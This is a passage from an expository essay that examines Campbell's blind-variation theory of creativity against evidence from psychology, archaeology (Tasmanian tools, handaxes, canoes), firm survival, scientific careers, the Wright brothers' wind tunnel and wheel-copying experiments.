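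Simonton also defines an idea's sightedness as p × u × v, which gives 0.72 for the extension cord and 0.018 for the pendulum. He concludes that highly creative ideas cannot be highly sighted, and therefore that creativity requires blind variation.

Simonton's 2022 article measures blindness by how low v is, and 1 − v is one of the three factors in its definition of creativity. The conclusion that creative ideas must be blind therefore follows from the definition and is not a discovery about creative ideas.

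Simonton anticipated this complaint and tried removing v from both definitions. Creativity becomes (1 − p) × u and sightedness becomes p × u, and they still move in opposite directions. But the two always add up to u, so if utility is fixed, one must fall when the other rises. Without v, the formulas also leave out what the creator knew, and Simonton points out that a lucky guess would then count as sighted.

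His other defence is that the definitions predict a pattern. If creativity is a product of three factors, most ideas should score low and a few should score very high, and the scores should vary more among blind ideas than among sighted ones. He confirmed this with a computer simulation of 10,000 hypothetical ideas, but the simulation only multiplied numbers and used no observations of people. If 1 − p, u and 1 − v are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.125 and only about 3 per cent of ideas score above 0.5, and the same is true of any three such numbers, whatever they stand for.

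Simonton's formula measures the state of the creator's mind, not the invention. He gives the case of the Pelton water wheel, which two inventors devised independently. One adapted it from an earlier device, and the other thought of it after a lucky accident. The wheels were identical, but by the formula the lucky inventor was more creative. An expert who sees at once how to solve a problem that nobody else could solve, and is rightly sure of the answer, scores zero, though most people would call that expert brilliant. Simonton can define creativity this way, but his formula then cannot show that innovation, in the ordinary sense of new things that work, depends on blindness.

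### What experts know in advance

Critics of Campbell, including the psychologist Robert Sternberg and the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta, reply that creative people are guided by what they know. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, reviews their evidence. Experts do better than novices on problems that call for a fairly creative solution. The psychologist Howard Gardner found in his case studies that creators usually need about ten years of study in a field before they produce an important idea. EURISKO, a computer program meant to make discoveries in many fields, produced masses of nonsense unless its programmers gave it a lot of specialist knowledge. Even laboratory volunteers trying to improve a wheel did not explore at random.

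The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner thinks people have conflated at least three claims by using the word "blind". Ideas could be random, meaning all of them are equally likely. They could be undirected, meaning an idea is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Or they could merely be unjustified, meaning nobody knows for certain whether an idea will work until somebody tests it.

When biologists call mutation blind, they mean that needing a particular mutation does not make an organism more likely to get it. Mutations are still not all equally likely, since ultraviolet light can make them more frequent and some parts of the genome mutate more than others. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutation is blind in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and exposing them to a virus that killed most of the cells. If the virus had caused resistance, each culture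 should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most cultures had few or none while some had a great many, because a resistant mutant that arose early, before the bacteria were exposed to the virus, had time to leave many descendants.

The equivalent experiment with people would test whether those who have never heard of Maier's two-string problem think of using pliers as a pendulum as often as those trying to solve it. They obviously don't. The problem prompts the idea, so ideas are not blind in the biologist's sense.

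Kronfeldner calls this connection coupling, and gives the example of August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's extensive knowledge of chemistry and of how benzene behaves led him to some structures and kept him from others, and he used the same knowledge to judge the structure he thought of. Similarly, the cook tries adding lemon to lentils because acid brightens the taste, and diners keep the recipe for the same reason.

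Maier's volunteers are better evidence for Campbell's side, because their knowledge did not direct them to the solution. According to Simonton, volunteers who had already worked with ordinary pendulums were no more likely to think of the pliers, and most people needed a hint from the experimenter. But this was a single puzzle, and the volunteers were not experts in anything relevant, so the result cannot show that years of chemistry were no help to Kekulé.

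Some defenders of blind variation place it in the unconscious, where it can't be observed. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas into huge numbers of combinations and that only the promising ones reach consciousness. Simonton's early work made a similar proposal. If so, a longer break from a problem should allow more shuffling and produce more insights. Kronfeldner reports experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues (1995) in which the length of the break made no difference. Insights became much more likely only when people had got stuck on a problem and then came across a relevant clue during the break.

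This counts against the hidden shuffling, but not against chance in general. Nobody stuck on a problem can foresee which clue will turn up, so the solution depends partly on luck. But only a person who has already struggled with the problem recognises the clue.

### Picasso's sketches

Pablo Picasso drew many preliminary sketches for *Guernica*, his 1937 painting of the bombing of a Basque town. The sketches survive in order, so psychologists have used them to look for trial and error in his work. Picasso drew far more variants than he used and sometimes returned to an earlier version after exploring others, and Simonton takes both as signs of trial and error. He argues that if Picasso had known what he was working toward, each sketch would have come closer to the painting than the one before.

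Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, rejects the inference in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011). She objects that an erratic sequence is not evidence of selection, because Darwin's theory explains how things become better adapted, not why they change erratically. She is right about this. The ten-round search described earlier, which keeps the best of 100 candidates each time, improves from round to round even if the variation is completely blind. Blindness implies only that the order of the 100 candidates within a round is unrelated to their quality. Steady improvement across rounds is therefore compatible with Campbell's theory. Erratic sketches would not confirm it, since a painter who kept changing his mind about the subject would also produce them.

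Gabora's deeper objection is that successive sketches are not rivals within a single generation. Ten soup stalls on a street exist at the same time, and the same diners judge them all. Picasso, by contrast, drew one sketch, learned from it, and wanted something different from the next. If each attempt changes the standard for judging the following one, the attempts never compete on equal terms.

Simonton allows variants to come one after another, as when an animal tries one action, fails, and tries another. Kronfeldner, otherwise a critic, also accepts that people can select among ideas that occur to them one at a time. This answers the objection that the sketches did not all exist at the same time, but not the objection that the standard for judging them changed.

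How much a moving standard matters depends on the task. Thomas Edison knew what he needed from a light-bulb filament, including durability, and those requirements did not change when one burned out. His hundreds of trials fit Campbell's description well because he judged them all by the same standard. Paintings fit it less well, yet Simonton expects blind variation to play a larger part in the arts than in the sciences, since artists agree less about what is good and can predict less about what will succeed. If Gabora is right, the theory is hardest to apply in the arts, because nobody can say how blind an artist's guess was without a fixed standard of success.

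### What remains if blindness has degrees

Most defenders of Campbell now accept that knowledge guides people to some extent. Simonton compares blindness to poor eyesight, which varies in degree. For example, James Watson had partial sight when he was trying to find how the four chemical bases pair up inside the DNA double helix. According to Simonton, Watson knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so each had a prior chance of about a quarter, and he tried them with cardboard models. If he had used a chemical finding known as Chargaff's rules, he could have seen much sooner which arrangement to try.

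Kronfeldner replies that this concession makes the theory trivial. If "blind" means only that the creator might be wrong, the theory excludes only two views, and few people hold either: that people can see the future, and that the mind passively receives correct theories from observation. By definition, someone who already knows the answer is not discovering it. She calls the debate "much ado about almost nothing" because both sides accept the same facts about how people think and disagree only about whether to describe them in Darwin's terms.

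Campbell answered that foresight itself comes from earlier blind trials. The cook knows about lemon because somebody once tried it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* likewise holds that all knowledge goes back to blind variation and selective retention at some earlier stage. The philosophers Stein and Lipton (1989) added that biological evolution is guided in the same sense. A species can evolve a whole wing only if it already has half of one, so past selection limits what can appear next in nature as well as in thought.

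Kronfeldner accepts that past selection limits both biological variation and new ideas, but thinks the comparison misses a difference. Tall trees give long-necked giraffes an advantage without making mutations for longer necks more likely. Kekulé, however, judged the benzene ring using knowledge that had also helped him think of it. That knowledge may have come from earlier trials, but this does not make his own guess blind.

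Inventors who have some sense of what will work need fewer tests than those who generate ideas blindly, but they need somebody else to do the testing. They can miss flaws in their own ideas, just as a cook who can't taste salt can't tell when a dish is too salty.

Suppose a locksmith facing the burglar's lock already knows the correct settings of 17 of its 20 dials. That knowledge cuts the number of possible combinations from 10^20 to 1,000, which the locksmith has to try one by one. Campbell's followers can credit trial and error with opening the lock, and his critics can credit knowledge, but both contributed. Whether to call the search "blind" is a matter of vocabulary, but it is a question of fact how much inventors know beforehand and whether they know less when the invention is more unusual.

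### What would count against the theory

Campbell's broad claim is that some selection process lies behind every gain in knowledge. In *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, Cziko argues that researchers could test this claim by looking for knowledge or adaptation that arises without selection. The immune system might have been such a case. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that an invading molecule acts as a mould on which the body shapes a matching antibody. If he had been right, the body would have gained knowledge of the invader directly, without making and discarding useless antibodies. Biologists later found instead that the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies beforehand and multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. Simonton reports that Pauling recommended much the same method to a student who wanted good ideas: "have lots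 of ideas and throw away the bad ones."

Simonton says his theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt. He admits that single cases cannot settle this. The poet Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of "One Art", a poem of 19 lines, but another poet may have written a masterpiece in one sitting. Creators' own accounts are also unreliable. Coleridge claimed that "Kubla Khan" came to him complete in an opium dream, but the surviving evidence contradicts him. Simonton therefore wants a large and representative sample of well-documented cases. He warns that the career records of scientists and artists are no substitute, because a finished work contains only the ideas that its creator kept.

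Even with such a sample, his test would be too easy to pass. The locksmith might fail 999 times before opening the lock and still know almost everything about it. The physicist Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful investigations, less than a tenth of a scientist's hopes and suggestions came true. Yet if there were millions of possible hypotheses and one in twenty of Faraday's was right, he had remarkable foresight. Many failures show that knowledge was incomplete, which no critic of Campbell denies.

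Some tests have failed because they were designed to test a stronger claim than the theory makes. In 2022 Malthouse and colleagues found that exposing people to randomness did not make them more creative. Simonton answered, correctly, that the theory does not require randomness, but this leaves fewer results that could count against it.

A better test would measure foresight. Before testing their candidate ideas, inventors would rank them by how well they expected each to work, and researchers would compare the rankings with the results. A correlation of zero would mean that the inventors were blind among the candidates they had thought of, and a correlation of one would mean that they did not need to test them. Researchers would also need to compare the inventors' candidates with those of people without their knowledge, since expertise may help inventors think of better candidates in the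 first place. If Campbell's theory is to amount to more than the claim that people can be wrong, it should predict that both kinds of foresight get weaker as ideas get further from what is already known. The theory would be wrong if inventors could judge their strangest ideas as accurately as their routine ones and produced good strange ideas as reliably as good routine ones.

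## Evidence from archaeology, firms and the careers of inventors

Objects are the only evidence left from most of human history, though the last few centuries also left company records, publications and some notebooks. This evidence can show which variants lasted and sometimes how quickly things changed, but it seldom shows how many variants people tried. There is also no record of which ideas the makers of the first fishing nets thought most promising before they tested them.

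### What Tasmania lost

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. The rising sea cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, according to Henrich, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, and men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north made almost everything in that toolkit and hundreds of other tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

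Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they did once have bone tools. At Rocky Cape, a site on the north-west coast, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago the bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from the island's sites around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks those bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Meanwhile, stone tools became finer.

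Henrich's explanation is that islanders could now choose their teachers only from among themselves. He started from an estimate of 4,000 islanders, left out children and assumed that men and women learned different crafts, which gave him 800 to 1,000 people learning any one skill. In his model, hard skills can decline in a group that small while easy ones improve.

Other archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up whatever was no longer worth the trouble. Greased skin might keep out the cold better than clothing, and hunters with plenty of seals might not bother to fish. Henrich answered by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is as windy and further south. Its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, yet they fished with nets, baited lines and barbed spears, wore sewn capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven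 tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate alone an unlikely explanation, but the two places differ in many ways besides population.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed the explanation in its best-documented case. Bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make. The maker breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Long after the last bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and learned a large repertoire of songs and stories. If a shrinking pool of learners loses the hardest skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the baskets.

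Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They left the full Tasmanian case for a separate paper, but pointed out in an appendix that people can drop an easy tool because they have lost a harder skill that gave it a purpose. People who can no longer make bowstrings, for example, have no use for arrows. Some of the Tasmanian bone tools were probably used to sew warm clothing, so the Tasmanians may have stopped sewing before they stopped making the tools. Because clothing rots, however, archaeologists can't tell which disappeared first. The researchers also disagree about the boats the Tasmanians still had. Vaesen and colleagues credit them with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

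### Comparisons across many societies

Henrich and colleagues wrote that their theory depends little on evidence from Tasmania, because other evidence supports it. Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that compared the effect of population with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. In two of them, larger populations had more complex toolkits. The other six found no such link, and four of those six found that only environmental risk mattered.

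One of the two supporting studies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), counted the kinds of fishing and other marine foraging tools in ten island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. The relationship with population is loose, since Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, and the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19. Vaesen and colleagues add that large societies tend to have specialists, who can practise one difficult craft all their lives. Hawaii might therefore have had better tools because its canoe builders did little else, even if few people learned the craft.

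Henrich and colleagues objected that several of the six negative results came from the same or very similar data and that one of the six papers contained no test. They also said that these studies had counted the wrong people, because the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A small band of foragers whose members visit and marry widely may belong to a very large pool of learners. This argument is faithful to Henrich's model, but unless researchers measure contact between groups separately, they can blame any negative result on counting the wrong people.

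The appendix contains some of the measurements that the dispute over Henrich's equations lacked. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. Their skill followed the lopsided Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of the typical loss and the spread suggested that a skill could well decline if its teachers were not good enough. Another study, by the anthropologist Robert Aunger, examined whom people copy. People in the Congo Basin tended to report that they had learned from a parent, but when Aunger compared their food taboos with their parents', he found that they had changed their taboos after about the age of 20. Food taboos are not a craft, and neither study shows what happened to bone tools, but both make it harder to dismiss Henrich's assumptions as merely convenient.

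Andersson and Read seem roughly right to conclude that population size cannot be defended as the main cause of cultural complexity but may be one cause among several.

### Errors too small to see

Archaeologists can also look for copying errors in artifacts. People generally cannot see a difference of less than about 3 per cent between two lengths, so a toolmaker who copies a spear point by eye can be off by that much without noticing, and the next maker then copies that point, including its error.

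Jelmer Eerkens and Carl Lipo worked out how copying errors accumulate in *Cultural transmission, copying errors, and the generation of variation* (2005). If many separate lines of copies begin with the same 10-centimetre point and a typical error is 3 per cent, the standard deviation in length between lines is about 1.5 centimetres after 25 successive copies and about 3 centimetres after 100. This happens even though every maker is trying to copy exactly.

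Eerkens and Lipo compared this prediction with projectile points (the tips of arrows and darts) from Owens Valley in California and with pots from eastern North America. The thickness of the points became more varied over time, much as their model predicted. The base width of the points and the diameter and thickness of the pots varied less than predicted. A filter may have kept these measurements within limits, since a point has to fit its shaft. Makers may also have copied the most common size instead of any one person's work, which would cancel out most individual errors.

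The handaxe, a stone tool that early humans made for more than a million years, is a more extreme case. In *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012) had volunteers resize pictures of a handaxe and found a typical copying error of 3.4 per cent. Among 2,601 real handaxes from 21 sites, the standard deviation of length was 30 per cent of the average. Unchecked copying errors of the volunteers' size would have produced more variation than that within 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. For unchecked errors to produce only the observed variation over 1.2 million years, each maker would have had to copy 20 times more accurately than the volunteers did.

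Handaxes that were awkward to hold may have gone out of use. But Kempe and colleagues also suggest that makers may not have copied size. Anyone who uses a handaxe soon learns what size suits the hand, so each generation could have rediscovered the right size, which would have kept size stable without retention.

Copying errors can even produce what looks like a trend. If one copy is 3 per cent too large and the next is 3 per cent too small, the result is 0.09 per cent smaller than the original. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes a model by Hamilton and Buchanan in which artefacts shrink in this way. Kempe and colleagues dispute that the average shrinks, because a few lines of copies grow very large and offset the shrinking of the others. Both can be right, since the typical line shrinks by about a sixth over 400 copies while the average stays the same. An archaeologist who finds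 points getting gradually smaller therefore cannot conclude from this alone that hunters preferred small ones.

Variety among projectile points does not prove that errors built up over generations. Bettinger and Eerkens (1997), in *Evolutionary Implications of Metrical Variation in Great Basin Projectile Points*, measured 5,285 points from the dry interior of the western United States. The average size of a feature accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in it, as expected if errors are proportional to size. Because a toolmaker's slips are also proportional to size, they attributed this variation to the making of each point rather than to how the craft passed between people.

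Two years later the same archaeologists studied how people had copied one another's designs, using points from about the time that the bow and arrow reached the region. The width of a point's base and its weight were closely correlated in central Nevada but hardly correlated in eastern California. Bettinger and Eerkens inferred that Nevadan hunters had copied a successful hunter's whole design, while Californians had taken the general idea and worked out each feature by experiment. However, the Nevadan pattern could also have arisen if only a few people there made the points.

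### Canoes

A Polynesian canoe has parts that affect whether the crew arrives, such as the hull and outrigger, and decorations that make no difference to how it sails. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, used this difference to look for filtering. In canoes from 11 island groups, they found that 96 functional traits had changed more slowly than 38 decorative ones, which they attributed to natural selection.

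Boat designs might have been selected by whether the people using them survived. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that explorers with better boats would more often have survived the long voyages to unsettled islands and passed on their designs.

But builders who know that a bad hull can drown them may copy good ones very carefully. Few bad hulls would then go to sea, and functional traits would change slowly because there is little variation, not because the sea removes it. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* similarly notes that it is difficult to separate selection on the canoes' structure from biases in what people choose to copy. Decorations might also change quickly because people want to look different from their neighbours. A filter slows change only when the existing design already suits the conditions, and it should speed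 change up on a new island with different timber and surf.

*Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania* (Beheim and Bell, 2011) tested whether the islands' environments or the order in which people settled them better explained where each canoe trait occurs. The two together consistently explained the distribution better than either alone. The builders had inherited their designs and adapted them, but how much of the adaptation was deliberate cannot be determined from the distribution of traits.

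### Firms that lasted

Survival is easier to measure in business. Roughly 80 per cent of new business establishments in the United States last a year, 50 per cent last five years and 35 per cent last ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures don't show whether the survivors were better run.

Alchian warned against this with a game borrowed from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. Half of the games end on the second toss. Yet by Alchian's figures, about a hundred of the million pairs are still playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand years. (A direct calculation gives 78 pairs and 8, which does not affect his point.) Somebody who met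 only those last few families might well mistake their luck for skill.

The game also reproduces a pattern that looks like learning. A pair that has played for one year has a 71 per cent chance of lasting another, and a pair that has played for ten years has a 95 per cent chance, although the players have not improved. Real firms are also less likely to close as they get older. Of American establishments that reach five years, about 70 per cent reach ten, compared with 71 per cent of the coin-tossers. The match is partly a coincidence, since real firms survive at a higher rate than the coin-tossers between their first and fifth years. Older firms may have learned something, or the weak ones may have closed early and left the strong ones. But a falling rate of closure is not evidence for either explanation, because luck alone can produce it.

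To tell luck from quality, researchers have to measure quality before the firms close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson did this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) for American factories making products that differ little between makers, such as sugar, bread and concrete. Factories that made more from the same inputs were less likely to close, so survival was not pure luck, but demand for a factory's output mattered more. The market filters for efficiency, but not very accurately, since a wasteful concrete plant with loyal customers nearby can outlast a more efficient one.

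Survival figures also cannot show where a firm's good ideas came from. For example, there are two accounts of how Honda entered the American motorcycle market. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group told the British government that Honda had followed a deliberate strategy built on low costs. Richard Pascale later interviewed the Honda executives responsible and published their version in *Perspectives on Strategy* (1984). They had gone to Los Angeles in 1959 to sell larger motorcycles, but these broke down when Americans rode them long distances at speed. People noticed the small 50cc Hondas the executives used for errands, and with nothing else to sell, the executives sold those. Honda had designed the small model with care and it was already a success in Japan, so they found only its American market by accident. The executives were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and they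 may have overstated the role of luck because it makes a better story.

### Hits and misses in a career

Scientists and artists produce many works over a lifetime, so their careers provide repeated trials by the same person. Simonton used these careers to support what he calls the equal-odds rule, under which the number of successful works a person produces is proportional to the total number, whatever the person's age. If one paper in 50 is a hit, a scientist who writes 50 papers can expect one hit and one who writes 200 can expect four.

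A hit rate that did not rise over a career would be good evidence for a large element of blindness, since people who learned to foresee success should have a higher hit rate later in life. The evidence has to be about the rate, because almost any theory predicts that prolific people will have more hits, just as people who buy more lottery tickets win more prizes.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues followed 2,887 physicists with long careers, as well as scientists in other fields, and counted the citations each of their papers received in its first ten years. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last, or any in between. Scientists tend to have their greatest success fairly early because they publish more papers then.

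So far this agrees with Simonton, but Sinatra and colleagues also found that scientists do not all have the same odds. In their model, the number of citations a paper receives is luck multiplied by Q. Luck varies from paper to paper and is drawn from the same distribution for everyone, while Q belongs to the scientist and hardly changes during a career. If two scientists with Qs of 2 and 4 each write a paper with a luck of 30, the papers receive 60 and 120 citations. If a hit means at least 100 citations, only the scientist with the higher Q has one, and that scientist will tend to have more hits over equal numbers of papers. The equal-odds rule therefore holds roughly within a career but not between careers.

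It is less clear what Q measures. Q could reflect knowledge that leads a scientist to better ideas, or better judgement about which to pursue, and either would count against blindness. It could also reflect a famous laboratory or a well-connected supervisor, because citations depend on who notices a paper as well as on how good it is. Growing fame should make Q rise during a career, but Q doesn't rise. However, an advantage that a scientist had from the start and never lost would keep Q steady.

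The random position of the best paper in a scientist's career is also weaker evidence for blindness than it looks. Scientists might get better at choosing problems but then take on harder ones, which could hide the improvement. Citations, like the other career records that Simonton warned about, don't show how many worse ideas the scientists rejected.

In *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018), Liu, Wang and colleagues showed that a person's best work can come at any point in a career, but that their second- and third-best works tend to come close to it in time. Independent draws from a lottery would not cluster like this. A 2021 follow-up found that before such a streak, artists, film directors and scientists had typically tried a wide range of styles or topics and then concentrated on one. Neither step alone was associated with a streak. This looks like variation,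 selection and retention within one person's career, and it requires the person to recognise a promising result.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, designed their early gliders with tables published by Otto Lilienthal. Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

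The Wright brothers built a six-foot wooden wind tunnel instead of altering their glider, trying again and hoping for a lucky change. They made its balances from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. In the last months of 1901 they ran quick tests on up to 200 model wings and careful ones on about 40. By changing one feature at a time, such as the curve of the wing or the ratio of its length to its width, they learned how each affected lift and drag. They found that long, narrow wings were much more efficient than the ones they had been using.

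The Wright brothers also found a mistake that other people had been copying. Calculations of lift used a figure for the pressure of moving air that dated back to the English engineer John Smeaton in 1759 and was about 50 per cent too high. Several experimenters had questioned it, but it remained in use for some 140 years, partly because nobody had needed to fly a wing that depended on it. In a 1908 magazine article, the brothers wrote of the existing scientific data that they "cast it all aside".

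Their next glider, in 1902, flew much as they had calculated. The powered aeroplane needed propellers, and they found no theory for designing them. They worked out that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle and used their tunnel data to calculate its shape. Their propellers turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. The aeroplane flew in December 1903.

The Wrights used the direction of each error to choose the next trial, which Campbell excluded from blind variation. A follower of Campbell can still fairly say that the wind tunnel was a vicarious selector and that 200 model wings is a lot of trials. The Wrights copied Lilienthal as well as they could, found that the copy failed and worked out why, so their improvements did not come from errors in copying. But the tunnel could not teach them to control an aircraft. They learned that in 1902 over several hundred glides,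 any of which could have killed them. Inventors can therefore have a lot of foresight about one part of a problem and still need dangerous trials to solve another.

### Failures that left no record

Most people who tried to fly never became famous as the Wrights did. A canoe that sank left no design for its builder's children to copy, and a scientist's abandoned idea receives no citations. Studying only the successes leads to survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as if they were everyone who took part. Alchian thought one could infer nothing from a firm's long life without knowing how many firms had started and what risks each had taken.

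The same applies to the claim that innovations are mostly errors that worked. Suppose workers make 10,000 copying errors, of which one in 200 helps, and 100 deliberate changes, of which one in five helps. Fifty improvements come from errors and 20 from design, so a historian who collects the improvements will find that most were accidents, even though a planned change was 40 times as likely to succeed. If the workers had made only 1,000 errors, five improvements would have come from errors and 20 from design, and the historian would conclude that planning mattered more. The success rates are the same in both cases, and only the number of errors, which nobody recorded, is different.

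The surviving record is also selective in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Stone outlasts bone, and both outlast wood, skin and string, which is one reason archaeologists argue about Tasmanian bone points rather than Tasmanian clothing. Successful people are often the only witnesses to how they succeeded, and they may misremember how much of their success they planned.

People record failures when they have a use for them at the time. The Wright brothers tabulated measurements of poor wings as well as good ones because they needed both to see how lift changed with shape. Anyone can therefore look up the performance of dozens of wings that the brothers never built at full size.

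## Experiments in which people copy and improve designs

In a laboratory, researchers can observe the failures that are missing from the historical record. They can ask a volunteer to improve a design, pass the result to the next volunteer and write down every attempt. They can also ask each volunteer why the design works, which is impossible with the makers of prehistoric tools such as handaxes.

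### A wheel that got faster

Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran an experiment with students in Lille and published it in 2019. They used a wheel with four spokes that rolled on its axle down a pair of sloping rails about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel go faster. Students chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter set the weights on the real wheel, and a program timed its descent.

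Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, so it speeds up sooner. But a wheel also starts faster if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side, because the heavy part then pulls the wheel round as it falls. Moving weights outwards to get this early push makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement balances the two effects.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student after the first saw the last two arrangements the previous student had tried, with their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did, which gave students a reason to pass on good wheels.

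The first students' last wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. The fifth students' last wheels averaged 145.7 metres per hour, or just under 25 seconds. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Although the wheels had improved, the fifth students understood them no better than the first. The first students got 4.6 predictions right on average and the fifth got 4.5, while guessing would give 3.3.

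The students could not have done this by judgement alone. They gave the right answer less than half the time, so if they had tried the same arrangements and passed them on in the same way, but kept whichever wheel looked faster, they would often have kept the wrong one. Timing each attempt measured the wheel's real speed, whether or not the student could explain it, which gave the students a filter with an accuracy close to 1.

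Derex and his colleagues ran a second set of 14 chains, in which each student wrote a short theory for the next one, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The theories did not make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received only a correct point about keeping weights near the axle, 17 received only a correct point about the centre of mass, six received both, and 18 received something irrelevant.

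A half-correct theory narrowed what students tried. Those who had read that weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students with no theory on test questions about compactness, but worse on questions about the centre of mass, probably because they had never seen what moving it would do. The gain and loss cancelled out for this wheel, which has only two properties that matter. Derex and his colleagues did not expect them to cancel out for something like a bow, where a theory about one property leaves many others unexplored.

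### How much the students already knew

The students did not place the weights at random. In both sets of chains, the centre of mass was usually either at the axle or above it on the downhill side, where it helps. Derex and his colleagues reported this and thought it had certainly sped up the improvement. They could not tell whether the students' hunches came from handling similar objects, from school or from an inborn sense of how things move. The experiment therefore shows that a design can improve while understanding stays the same, but not that it can improve among people who understand nothing.

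A team in Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak doubted that understanding had stayed the same. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that "no difference" was always the wrong answer in the Lille test. A student who expected the three answers to be right about equally often might choose it for a third of the questions and lose those points. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and ran their own chains in February 2020. The wheels got faster again, but this time understanding improved too.

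The flaw was real, but it probably could not have hidden a large gain by itself. Suppose students in every generation chose "no difference" for a third of the questions, whatever the wheels looked like. If their success on the other questions had risen from 60 to 90 per cent, their average score would have risen from 4 to 6, but the actual average in Lille fell slightly.

The Lyon team found the same link between speed and understanding in a later experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, in which participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The designs still became more alike over the generations, and the team concluded that people were partly reconstructing good designs by reasoning. If so, a design can last even when people copy it badly, because each learner works out the missing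 parts. Handaxe makers may have done the same with size.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They too removed the "no difference" option. Scores on the test rose slightly over the generations but were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people built. The researchers also graded the written theories from 0 to 4. These grades improved over the first four generations, and higher grades went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test had been a poor measure all along, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

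Their theory grades have a weakness too. Someone who inherits a fast wheel can see that its weights are near the axle and write that they should be there, in which case the good theory would result from the good wheel rather than cause it. The Lyon finding has the same problem, since people may understand more because they have seen better wheels.

Researchers can settle this by varying how much people can understand and comparing the resulting designs. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did so with 900 people in two online experiments, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*. In each experiment, people in a third of the chains adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. People in another third adjusted four sliders and were not told about a wheel, although each setting earned the same as the matching wheel. For the remaining chains, the researchers scrambled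 the payoffs, so that each setting had a fixed reward picked at random. A good setting then gave no clue about the settings next to it, so no knowledge could have helped, and the search was blind in Campbell's sense.

Earnings rose in all three groups. With scrambled payoffs, people in the first experiment earned about 1.3 pence more per attempt with each generation, out of a possible 40 pence. They found good settings by luck, and the next person started from them. This is better evidence than the Lille experiment that a design can improve without anyone understanding it, because scrambled payoffs have no pattern to understand.

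People whose sliders followed the wheel's pattern earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with scrambled payoffs. But much of this advantage was there from the start and did not come from learning. People tend to begin with symmetrical settings, and a wheel with its weights at equal distances always rolls, while about two-thirds of the other arrangements don't move at all. Starting symmetrically therefore helped people whose sliders worked like a wheel, even if they didn't know why.

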